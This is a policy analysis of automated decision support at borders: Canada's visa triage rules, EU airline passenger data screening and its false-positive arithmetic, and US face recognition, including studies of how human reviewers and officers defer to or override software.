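Applicants now get somewhat more information without going to court. Moving2Canada's *Refusals Now Include Officer Decision Notes* reports that since July 2025, IRCC has included the officer's notes with refusal letters for visitor visas and some other applications. The notes can show applicants whether the officer addressed their evidence, but not what was on the officer's screen.

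### The directive and its four levels

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets administrative rules for federal departments, has had a policy on automated decisions since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This definition covers both autonomous decision systems and decision support systems, which are usually treated as separate categories. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

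A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's risks and the measures taken against them. The result places the system at one of the four levels set out in the directive's April 2023 text.

| Level | Expected impact | How lasting | Must a human take the final decision? | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | No | No special approval |
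| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | No | No special approval |
| III | High | Can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | Yes | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Yes | The Treasury Board |

Levels III and IV also require a human to intervene at specific points before the final decision. Starting at level II, a department must have at least one qualified expert review the system and must tell the public in plain language that it uses automation.

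The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring. The government also added more detailed questions to the impact assessment and more space for explaining a system's effects. Das and colleagues later criticised the visitor visa assessment for leaving little room for such detail, because only nine of its 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer.

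The visitor visa system is at level II, so the directive's table doesn't require a human to make the final decision. Canada's immigration act also allows automated systems to make decisions. IRCC's promise that an officer will always decide is therefore largely its own policy. IRCC has already chosen to fully automate decisions on some travel authorisations and some emergency travel applications from Ukrainians.

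#### Whose harm counts

The system affects hundreds of thousands of people a year but received a moderate rating. Das and colleagues found that IRCC had assessed its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only makes favourable findings. IRCC explains this reasoning further in its assessment of the work permit tools. It argues that most refusals don't have permanent effects, since applicants can reapply or go to court, and that the tools can't refuse anyone. It therefore concludes that the tools themselves cause no negative impacts.

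That conclusion leaves out the effect of the sorting on applicants the tools don't approve. It is also hard to reconcile with the directive's purpose, because if a department could always attribute a refusal entirely to the officer, almost no decision support system would count as harmful, and there would be little reason for the directive to cover such systems. IRCC can fairly reply that its officers would have assessed these applicants anyway. This is the usual defence of one-sided automation, and whether it holds depends on how officers treat the cases left to them.

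The duty to explain refusals raises a similar problem. At level II, an applicant denied a benefit should learn what role the system played and what output it produced. But in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari said that applicants rarely find out how their files moved through the system. She said the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part, and that they have no formal way to challenge the category their file was put in. IRCC pointed in reply to the written reasons that refused applicants receive and their ability to request reconsideration, but neither shows them how the software sorted their files.

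Officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) have used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool, since 2018, but IRCC's list of tools gives Chinook's impact assessment as "in progress". IRCC says that tools which don't make or recommend decisions don't need an assessment.

### Are refusals still human?

Officers formally make the decisions to refuse visitor visas. None of the evidence shows software at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refusing one, and the Federal Court has found in particular cases that an officer made the decision. Critics argue that an officer can still contribute very little judgment.

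One of their concerns is speed. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend an average of less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. That would leave little time to read bank statements, employment letters and a travel plan. But the average can hide longer reviews of harder cases when software has already approved eligibility in the easy ones. If 60% of files took half a minute and the other 40% took four minutes, the average would be 1.9 minutes. To tell whether officers rush refusals, one would need to know how long they spend on refused applications alone.

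Some of Chinook's 35% increase in output may come from officers spending less time waiting for screens to load. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) says the tool was intended to reduce delays caused by slow systems and internet connections. The increase therefore does not prove that officers read less.

The evidence about standard wording is more direct, because anyone can read a refusal. Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration says she routinely sees refusals that state only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", without discussing the applicant's evidence. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit post about a traveller who was refused a transit visa partly because his finances were insufficient, although he had reported C$1,500 for a stop of about four hours to change planes in Canada. The account is unverified. The study collected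 3,227 posts, but only about 5% fell into the groups directly about visitor visas, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to post.

Formulaic reasons don't prove that software influenced the decision. An officer may have thought carefully and then used a stock phrase, and officers could write poor reasons without Chinook. But software that generates reasons makes it easier to refuse an application without explaining how the officer assessed it. Judgments like *Safarian* therefore matter more to applicants than the general statement in *Haghshenas* that an officer made the decision.

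#### Learning from earlier refusals

IRCC's models estimate how an officer would decide an application, not whether the applicant would leave Canada on time. If officers wrongly refused many applicants of a certain kind in the past, the models learn from those refusals as if they were correct.

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally likely to respect their visas, but officers approved 97% of the first group and 80% of the second. If IRCC automatically approved the eligibility of groups with an approval rate above 95%, it would do so for the first group and send everyone in the second to officers. The software would refuse nobody, but the second group would wait longer and face more scrutiny because officers had approved it less often in the past. If officers then took the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign, they could refuse more of the second group, and the next round of training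 would include those refusals. This could reinforce the difference, as with ETIAS's risk indicators.

To guard against bias, IRCC has lawyers check the rules against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, analysts look for discriminatory effects, and staff compare the tools' results with officers' decisions on applications they reviewed in full. This comparison can reveal bias that the software introduced, but not bias that it copied from officers, because the results would match.

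In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for study permits among French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That finding concerned student applications, so it doesn't show that the visitor visa models learned from biased decisions. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the sorting system produces uneven results. Reviewers could give officers a random sample of applications without showing how the software had sorted them, then compare their decisions with the ones IRCC made. They would also need evidence of which visitors left on time, since agreement between officers doesn't show that their decisions were right.

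## Screening of airline passenger data in the European Union

The EU screens airline passengers, including its own citizens, with software that compares their booking data with police databases and with patterns that investigators associate with crime. The software is a decision support system because it flags passengers but can't admit or refuse them, and a person has to review each flag before it goes to the police or customs. Most of the flags turn out to be wrong.

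### What airlines send

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2016) lists 19 kinds of data in these files, including names, contact details, means of payment, itinerary, travel agent, seat and baggage. Airlines must give the authorities any of this data they already have, but they don't have to collect it for them.

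Article 8 of the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires airlines to send passenger data 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. The data goes to a passenger information unit, which each member state sets up within a crime-fighting authority. The unit may use the data only against terrorism and a list of serious crimes, such as drug trafficking and people smuggling, and not to look for tourists who might overstay.

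Passengers supply much of this information when they book, and nobody verifies it. A misspelt surname can therefore cause screening to miss a wanted person or confuse an innocent passenger with someone else.

### Known people and suspicious patterns

Article 6(3) allows the unit's software to do two things with the data before a flight arrives or leaves.

Authorities may compare passenger data with databases, such as lists of wanted people or stolen passports, to find people they already know about. The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) describes a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences whose booking produced a match at least a day before his flight left. Officers arrested him when he landed.

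The software may also compare the data with criteria that the unit has set in advance. This can pick out people nobody suspected. One rule might flag passengers who bought a last-minute ticket in cash on a route that drug traffickers often use. Others flag luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip, or a longer and more expensive route than an ordinary traveller would choose. Like the ETIAS screening rules, these criteria describe a type of traveller. Article 6(4) forbids basing them on race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things.

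False database matches usually occur because two people share a name, and a reviewer can often resolve them by checking a date of birth. Errors in pattern matching are harder to resolve because the match itself may be accurate. For example, a passenger may have paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that fits the pattern, yet be wrongly flagged as a possible trafficker. The reviewer cannot check that inference against any single fact.

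### Where a person must act

| Step | Who must act in the passenger's case | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds no match | Nobody | None needed |
| The software flags a passenger | Nobody | Article 6(3) |
| The unit passes the case to the police or another authority | A reviewer in the unit, who must examine the match individually | Articles 6(5) and 6(6) |
| The authority takes a decision that harms or significantly affects the passenger | An officer, who may not rely on the automated result alone | Article 7(6) |

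If no one at the passenger information unit acts on a flag, it stays there and nothing happens to the passenger at the airport. People are therefore involved at two points, first at the unit and then at the authority that receives the case. The European Commission treats even an extra check on arrival as an adverse effect, so on its reading a flag alone cannot justify pulling someone out of the queue.

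Staff at the unit open the records of passengers the software has flagged, but not those of passengers who match nothing. The European Commission accepts that, for this reason, a false flag intrudes on a person's rights more than storing the data does.

### One million passengers

According to the European Commission, software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data national passenger information units collected in 2019. The units reviewed these matches and passed on 0.11% of the total to the competent authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%.

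| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped after human review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags dropped | 84% | 81% |

The screening leaves the vast majority of travellers alone, which the European Commission presents as a sign that it is well targeted. But reviewers rejected about four of every five flags in 2019.

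One should expect a high share of wrong flags when the people sought are rare, even if the software is well made. Suppose that 100 of a million passengers are involved in the crimes the unit is looking for. The software flags 90 of them, which would be very good, and wrongly flags only 0.58% of the other 999,900, or about 5,800 people. It flags roughly 5,890 people in total, close to the real figure for 2019, and only 1.5% of them are people the unit is looking for.

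In general, if p is the share of passengers who are involved in such crimes (the base rate), s is the share of those people the software flags, and f is the share of other passengers it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

When very few passengers are wanted, the false flag rate affects the share of correct flags far more than the detection rate does. If the software caught all 100 wanted passengers instead of 90, the share of correct flags would rise only from 1.5% to 1.7%. To make half of the flags correct while still catching 90 people, the unit would have to cut the false flag rate from 0.58% to about 0.009%, or 1 innocent passenger in 11,000.

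A higher base rate also makes a flag more likely to be correct. If 1,000 of the million passengers were involved, about 13% of those flagged by the same software would be involved. Nobody knows the true number, so these shares are illustrations, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The 1,100 passengers whom the units passed on in 2019 were not necessarily guilty either. If reviewers in the first example kept all 90 of the right people and passed on 1,100, about 8% of the people they reported would be involved in crime. The yearly statistics do not show the actual share, because Article 20 does not require countries to report what the police found, only how many passengers' data they collected and exchanged and how many passengers they identified for further examination.

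The passenger information units that screen the data often don't know what came of the cases they passed to the police and other authorities. Unit staff told the European Commission that they needed this feedback to improve the screening but received little of it. Some authorities cited confidentiality, and those in one country believed that national law gave them no basis for reporting back on individual cases.

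The European Commission's examples show that the screening finds some offenders. In one case, a passenger matched criteria suggesting that he might be travelling to a terrorist training camp. A person then studied his travel history and found that he had gone there many times while trying to hide his final destination. Investigators later confirmed his links to a violent extremist group. But these examples were chosen by national authorities and can't show how many innocent people the units examined for each success.

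### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive remained in force.

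Citing the European Commission's review, the judges said that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. (By the review's percentages, this is correct for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019.) They accepted that so many errors limited the system's usefulness but didn't think this made it unsuitable, because it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. However, they held that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

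The main legal defence of screening every passenger fails if the reviewers do their work poorly. The judges therefore set out what countries must do to make the review effective.

Reviewers need objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. They must also check for discrimination. They must not pass on a match if nothing supports a reasonable suspicion or if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authority that receives the case must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. The unit has to document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.

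The judgment also limits what the software can look for. The unit may use only databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert, so it may not search whatever other data an intelligence service holds. Its criteria must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. A neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people of a certain ethnic origin or religion at a particular disadvantage. A rule about a certain route could therefore be unlawful if most of the route's passengers belong to one ethnic group and the rule adds little about their conduct.

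### Self-learning systems and the right to contest

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as excluding self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The judges' second reason concerned opacity. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't properly check the match, and the individual review loses its purpose. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, guaranteed by Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because they can't show that the result was discriminatory or mistaken.

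A reviewer can see which facts triggered the rule about late cash tickets and look for an innocent explanation in the rest of the booking. A passenger who learned of the rule could argue that it mostly catches people of one origin, or that he paid by card. If a program instead gave him a score of 0.83, based on thousands of weights that change every week, neither the reviewer nor the passenger would know what to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023) similarly notes that bias can be even harder to challenge than the decision itself.

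The two reasons exclude slightly different systems. If a unit trained a neural network on old cases, had staff approve it and then kept it fixed, the wording about self-learning might allow it, but the network could be just as opaque as one that modified itself. Canada's decision trees would probably do better on both counts, because staff approve each rule and can read it. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), this part of the judgment is ambiguous, but it implies that units may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions.

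The judgment doesn't entitle passengers to see the criteria as soon as an officer stops them, since smugglers could use the criteria to avoid detection. But the authorities must make sure that a person can understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it. Another Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary adds that data protection officers and national regulators must have strong rights of access to the criteria.

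This protection is hard to use in practice. If a reviewer dismisses a flag, the passenger will normally never hear of it. A passenger whom customs officers search at the airport may think he was chosen by chance or because of his appearance. He can contact the unit's data protection officer under Article 5(3), but he will only think to do so if he suspects that his booking led to the search.

### Changes since the judgment

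Countries have been slow to change their laws and practice to comply with the Court of Justice's judgment. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. In March 2025, almost three years after the Court of Justice ruled, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, was still recommending how governments should adapt their national laws. Its advice covered how to choose flights and how long to keep data, because the Court of Justice had also ruled that countries could not keep every passenger's data for the full five years the directive allowed.

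The choice of flights affects the base rate. The directive requires screening only on flights between the EU and other countries, but lets governments add flights within the EU. Yang and colleagues report, citing the European Commission, that every member state but one had done so. According to a 2022 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a country that faces no terrorist threat of the required kind can't include all flights within the EU, but may select certain routes, travel patterns or airports if it has indications that justify them.

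A government that selected flights at random would wrongly flag fewer passengers, but the same share of its flags would be wrong. If it selected flights carrying a higher proportion of offenders, a larger share of its flags would be right, even with the same software.

In December 2024 the EU also adopted two regulations to replace its rules on advance passenger information (the identity data in the passport and details of the flight). Regulation 2025/12 covers border checks, and Regulation 2025/13 covers terrorism and serious crime. They generally require airlines to capture the passport data by machine and send it through a central router, which eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems, has to build. These duties start only after the router is in operation, so the regulations have not yet changed what most reviewers see.

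Once the rules on verified passport data apply, they should reduce false database matches. A reviewer with a reliable date of birth and passport number can quickly distinguish two men with the same name, and the software may be able to do so before it raises a flag. The rules will do much less to reduce false matches against screening criteria, because passport data doesn't show why someone bought a late ticket in cash.

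### What makes the review effective

Reviewers reject about four flags in five, which is good evidence that they don't simply approve whatever the software produces, as automation bias would lead them to do. But the European Commission's percentages combine database matches with matches against criteria, where judgment matters more. If most flags come from databases and most of the rejected ones are obvious cases of shared names, reviewers might be rejecting those in seconds while approving the criteria matches with little scrutiny. *Artificial intelligence at EU borders* (Dumbrava, 2021), a research paper for the European Parliament, warns that having a human in the loop may not be enough to deal with the risks of profiling.

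#### Time

The statistics that Article 20 requires don't include the time reviewers spend on each match, which would depend on staffing. At the 2019 rate, a country with 50 million passengers a year would get about 295,000 matches, or roughly 800 a day. If 30 reviewers each worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have about 18 minutes for each match, and 10 reviewers would have about 6. Six minutes may be plenty for comparing two dates of birth, but it is very little for studying a travel history and deciding whether it supports a reasonable suspicion.

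The time for review is also limited, because the data arrives at most two days before departure and a warning is much less useful once the passenger has left the airport. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the units must have the staff and equipment they need for the review, but it didn't set a minimum.

#### Information beyond the flag

A reviewer who sees only the facts that triggered a criterion can confirm little more than that the software applied it correctly. He would fail the test that Baum and Laux proposed, because he couldn't reach the same judgment independently. In the training camp case, the travel history made the pattern suspicious. Another passenger's history might have shown that he visited his mother there every spring.

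Reviewers therefore need information that could prove the software's result wrong. The Court requires the criteria to include exonerating circumstances, which helps, but those circumstances are then already part of the software's assessment. Review adds most when the reviewer can consult information that the criteria don't cover.

#### Records of overturned flags

Article 12(5) of the directive allows, but does not require, a unit to keep a match that a reviewer has rejected, to avoid repeating the mistake. This matters most to people who fly often. Without this record, someone who shares a name with a wanted person could be flagged on every trip and would depend on a different reviewer each time to reject the match.

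Such records would also show which criteria work. If reviewers had rejected 990 of a rule's 1,000 flags, the unit would have good reason to rewrite the rule. The judgment requires units to use this experience when they revise their criteria, to reduce false positives. They can do that only if they record which rule caused each flag and why the reviewer rejected it.

The logs that Article 13(6) requires must show when and for what purpose someone consulted a passenger's data and, as far as possible, who it was. They need not give the reasons for rejecting a match. In 2020, the European Commission found that three countries had not correctly written into law what the logs must contain.

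A unit that recorded its reviewers' reasons could also test the reviewers by giving their old cases to a colleague who didn't know the first decision. As with Canada's visa officers, agreement between two reviewers wouldn't prove that either was right, so the unit would still need to know what the police found.

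## Face recognition as an aid to the passport officer

Unlike a reviewer of airline data, who works before passengers arrive, a passport officer has the traveller in front of her and a queue waiting. In the United States she also gets the result of a face comparison, often before she asks a question. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the country's passport desks, uses face recognition at every airport with international arrivals. By October 2026 it had checked more than a billion travellers this way, including those at departures and at land and sea crossings, according to Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*.

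The officer still decides whether a visitor may enter, and she also checks the software's face comparisons. Psychologists have found that people who review such comparisons often do worse than the software would have done alone.

### From the passenger list to the officer's screen

Airlines send CBP a list of the passengers on each flight. CBP's matching service uses the lists to collect photographs of those people that the government already holds. CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) names passports, visas and earlier border crossings among the sources. The service converts each photograph into a template, a string of characters that represents the face, and stores the templates as a "gallery".

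When a traveller reaches the desk, a camera photographs her and the service searches the gallery for her face. This is face identification in a small collection, because the gallery holds only people whom CBP expects that day. CBP has no passenger list for people who cross a land border on foot, so there it compares the live photo with the one in the traveller's document.

At airports, CBP calls the process Simplified Arrival. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, describes it in a rule that took effect in December 2025, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025). A successful face match now brings up the traveller's record, which officers used to retrieve by scanning the passport. DHS argues that this leaves officers more time to interview people.

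US citizens can refuse the photograph and ask an officer to check their passport by hand. Foreign travellers generally can't, and DHS may deny them entry if they refuse. CBP discards citizens' photographs within 12 hours, while DHS can keep those of foreigners for up to 75 years, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly airport installs new biometric tech to speed up inspections* (2026).

### What a match settles

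A match means the traveller's face closely resembles a photograph of someone on the list. It doesn't show why she has come or whether she will leave. Under the DHS rule, a CBP officer must still determine whether she is admissible, so for a foreign visitor face recognition is decision support. When CBP tested an earlier version at Dulles airport near Washington, it told officers in a briefing that the tool was no substitute for "your own good judgment".

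If the software finds no match, the officer examines the passport herself. She can also take fingerprints, since every desk has a reader, or send the traveller for a longer inspection. DHS admits that failed matches have sometimes caused improper delays.

As at a passport gate, a failed match may come from an old photograph or a bad angle rather than an impostor. CBP may also have no photograph to compare with the traveller's face. According to its 2018 assessment, it had none of people on their first visit under the Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of certain countries come for up to 90 days without a visa. The failed search is then no evidence either way about the traveller's honesty, but the officer can still compare the traveller's face with the passport.

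CBP says its face matching is more than 98% accurate. DHS uses that figure for the share of travellers the system successfully matches, so it doesn't measure how often the system matches someone to the wrong person. On a flight of 300 people, a 98% match rate would leave six for the officer to check by other means. According to ID Tech Wire, a January 2025 DHS report found that CBP's matching succeeded at least 97% of the time in every demographic group. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* gives an average above 99% for the department's fully operational systems.

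Impostors are much rarer than failed matches. CBP says it has detected more than 2,300 impostors since 2018, according to Infobae's *Más de 1.000 millones de viajeros ya fueron verificados con reconocimiento facial* (2026). That is about one for every 435,000 travellers checked. If the system failed to match 2% of a billion travellers, it produced 20 million failed matches, and at most about one in 8,700 of them involved a detected impostor.

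The ratio at airports is probably lower still. In *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use*, Gilmer reports that a CBP official said the "vast majority" of roughly the first thousand impostors were caught along the Mexican border. These counts can't include impostors whom both the software and the officer missed, and they don't show whether the software or the officer noticed the rest first. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes an officer at a crossing from Canada who detected a facial mismatch while using Simplified Arrival and stopped an impostor, but she might have done the same with only the passport.

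### Enhanced Passenger Processing

CBP has gone further with US citizens through Enhanced Passenger Processing, which began as a trial at Dallas Fort Worth airport and expanded nationally in August 2025. By early 2026 it was running at 15 US airports and six airports abroad where CBP inspects passengers before they fly, according to HSToday's *CBP and Philadelphia Airport Launch Enhanced Passenger Processing for U.S. Travelers*.

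A citizen walks up to a camera, which photographs her automatically. The system compares the picture with photographs on file, verifies her identity and citizenship, runs law enforcement checks and creates the record of her entry. The identity check takes about 2.5 seconds, according to Houston Airports' *New technology to speed up customs clearance at Bush Airport* (2025). *Minneapolis CBP Introduces Enhanced Passenger Processing to Summer Travelers*, a CBP announcement reproduced by HSToday, says the system "fully automates the Simplified Arrival process" and gives a complete assessment before the traveller reaches an officer.

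Accounts differ on what the officer does next. Houston Airports lists brief questions from an officer as a step in the process and says officers make all security decisions. A reporter for The Points Guy, a travel website, watched the lane at Dallas and saw most people clear it within seconds. The officer "supervising the lane" asked only some travelers a question or two.

Neither account makes clear whether a citizen has to wait for the officer's approval or can walk on if the officer does nothing. In the second case, the officer would be on the loop. The European rule that a guard must "authorise" a crossing at an automated gate is unclear in the same way.

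By automating the identity check for citizens, CBP has automated most of the decision to admit them, because citizens have a right to enter. Once the system confirms who a citizen is, the immigration question is almost settled, and the officer mainly has to deal with customs and any arrest warrant. The change would matter less for visitors, who must still persuade an officer that their plans are genuine after their faces match.

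According to CBP's 2018 assessment, staff manually reviewed matches identifying US citizens to confirm them. The Houston lanes handled more than 49,000 citizens in about two weeks, or over 3,000 a day. If the review comes after the traveller has left the airport, it can't stop an impostor.

CBP reports that waiting times for citizens have fallen by 25%. The Hawai‘i Department of Transportation's *Enhanced Passenger Processing Launches at HNL* (2025) adds that processing time has fallen by 74%. Foreign travellers may gain too, because the lanes free officers and desks. CBP says their longest waits dropped from over 50 minutes to under 35 during the Dallas trial. These figures don't measure whether officers now catch more or fewer people who shouldn't enter.

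CBP is extending the approach to Global Entry, its paid scheme for pre-vetted travellers. Cameras replaced the scheme's kiosks at Philadelphia in October 2026, and CBP expects to install them at up to 38 terminals, according to Centre for Aviation's *US CBP deploys updated Global Entry arrival processing experience at Philadelphia Airport* (2026).

### How well people match faces

In its 2025 rule, DHS defends combining officers with software by noting that people can benefit from a machine's help in comparing faces, "and vice versa". It cites three studies. Judging by their titles, two are about how feedback and time pressure affect face matching. Only the third combines people with algorithms, using a method that passport desks don't use.

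People recognise friends easily even in bad photographs, but they are surprisingly poor at comparing the faces of strangers. *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015) reports that observers make errors on 10 to 20% of pairs even when both pictures are sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day. Observers make more errors when the photographs are older or they have less time.

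Passport officers make mistakes when they match faces to photographs. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test in which thirty officers of the Australian Passport Office compared people standing at their desks with photographs on a screen. They wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

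In a second test, the officers compared pairs of photographs and did no better than students. They also did no better than the general public on a standard face-matching test. Some individuals were very accurate, but neither length of service nor training explained the difference. An authority that wants good face matchers would therefore do better to test its staff than to rely on seniority.

The officer's task is harder when software offers several faces to choose from. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave participants real passport photographs, each with a list of similar faces that commercial software had found. Participants had to pick out the same person or say that the person wasn't there. Students got more than half of the lists wrong. Officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work did no better, but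 specialist facial examiners, whose job is detailed comparison, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

Checking these lists resembles a passport office's search for duplicate applications. An officer at an American desk normally compares one traveller with one record, so the 50% error rate doesn't apply to her. Daily use of face recognition software hadn't made the officers better at comparing faces, and that finding does apply to her.

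### When the software answers first

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which observers compared pairs of faces while a label on the screen showed what a computer had decided about each pair. Most labels correctly described the pair as the same person or as different people, but some were wrong and others left the question unresolved. In all three experiments, observers made more mistakes on pairs with a wrong label.

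*Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) examined how seeing an identity decision affects the way people compare faces. In the study, 376 volunteers rated how alike two faces were. Some saw a decision they believed came from a computer, some saw one they believed came from a person, and the rest saw none. Seeing a decision shifted the average rating by a full step on the scale. Its supposed source made no difference, although the volunteers said they trusted human judgment less.

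The labels shifted the volunteers' threshold for accepting a match, much as an authority can adjust a gate's threshold, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. When the screen showed "same person", volunteers accepted weaker resemblances, so at a border they would catch fewer impostors and stop fewer honest travellers.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments and distinguishes two kinds of error in automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. A passport officer makes an error of omission if she doesn't notice an impostor after the software has reported a match. She makes an error of commission if she treats an honest traveller as an impostor because the match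 failed, despite good evidence in his passport.

Parasuraman and Manzey trace much of the problem to attention. People with several tasks watch the automated one less closely. This affects experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. Howard's volunteers had no other task, which may be why their attention held up. An officer who is also reading a record and listening to an answer could suffer from both effects, and telling her to look harder would address only one of them.

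A passport officer is sometimes right to defer to face recognition software. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time and the officer 90% of the time, with independent errors. Only the software is right in 9.9% of cases, and only the officer is right in 0.9%. These are the cases where they disagree, and the software is right in about 11 out of 12 of them, so an officer with no other evidence should usually follow it.

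*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) describes five experiments with a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. Its decisions were based on how a real algorithm had performed on the same faces. Participants were clearly more accurate when they saw these decisions than when they worked unaided, but they were never as accurate as the system alone.

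Carragher and Hancock also tested errors that should have been easy to catch, by having the system fail only on pairs that more than 89% of unaided people judged correctly. Participants still let many of those errors stand, and they overruled many correct decisions as well. They therefore couldn't tell which of the system's decisions to trust, rather than simply trusting it too much.

### What an override has to achieve

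Poorly chosen overrides can make an officer and the software less accurate together than the software is alone. Suppose the software judges 10,000 pairs of faces and gets 9,900 right. An officer then reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, perhaps because she feels she ought to disagree sometimes. She reverses about 495 correct verdicts and 5 wrong ones, leaving about 9,410 correct. Accuracy falls from 99% to 94.1%.

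More generally, let *a* be the software's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong verdicts that the officer reverses, and *f* the share of its correct verdicts that she reverses. The team's accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h − af

The middle term represents the errors the officer corrects, and the last term represents the errors she introduces. She improves accuracy only if h ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a).

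| Software's accuracy | Accuracy after random reversal of 5% | How many times likelier she must be to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | more than 9 |
| 99% | 94.1% | more than 99 |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | more than 999 |

As face recognition software improves, the officer needs a better reason to overrule it. If she goes with her own judgment whenever she disagrees with the software, the two together are only as accurate as she is alone.

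A passport officer can improve on very accurate face recognition software if she overrules it rarely and for a specific reason. If the software is 99% accurate, and she reverses half of its errors but only one in a thousand of its correct verdicts, their combined accuracy rises to 99.4%. She is unlikely to become that selective by looking at the same two faces again. Fingerprints could make her that selective, because old photographs and bad lighting don't affect them. Knowing that the traveller has an identical twin, or that US Customs and Border Protection has no earlier photograph of the traveller, could also do so.

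Counting every error equally makes more sense in a laboratory than at a border. If an override only leads to a fingerprint scan, a mistaken one delays an honest traveller by a minute or so, and CBP may reasonably accept thousands of such mistakes to catch one impostor. If the officer treats her doubt as grounds for refusal, the same mistake is far more serious. A sensible procedure would therefore let officers order a further check on a hunch but require stronger grounds for refusing entry.

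### Combining independent judgments

The third study that DHS cites gives better reason for optimism about people and algorithms working together. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested four algorithms and 184 people, including 57 forensic facial examiners and 31 students. Each person rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners could use their own tools and had three months to finish.

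The researchers measured the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen pair of images of the same face as more alike than a randomly chosen pair of images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median student scored 0.68 and the median examiner 0.93. The algorithms, which dated from 2015 to 2017, ranged from 0.68 to 0.96.

Phillips and colleagues averaged each examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The median score rose to 1, better than two examiners achieved together. The test had only 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, which allow 96 comparisons between the two kinds, so a score of 1 is less impressive than it would be on a large test. The improvement was still real, and it came from the examiners and the algorithm making different mistakes.

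The examiners judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's answers, and the researchers combined the two sets of ratings afterwards. At an American passport desk, the traveller's record comes up because the software has found a match, so the officer sees the software's answer before forming her own opinion. Any label effect like the one Howard and colleagues measured would pull her judgment towards that answer, even when it is wrong.

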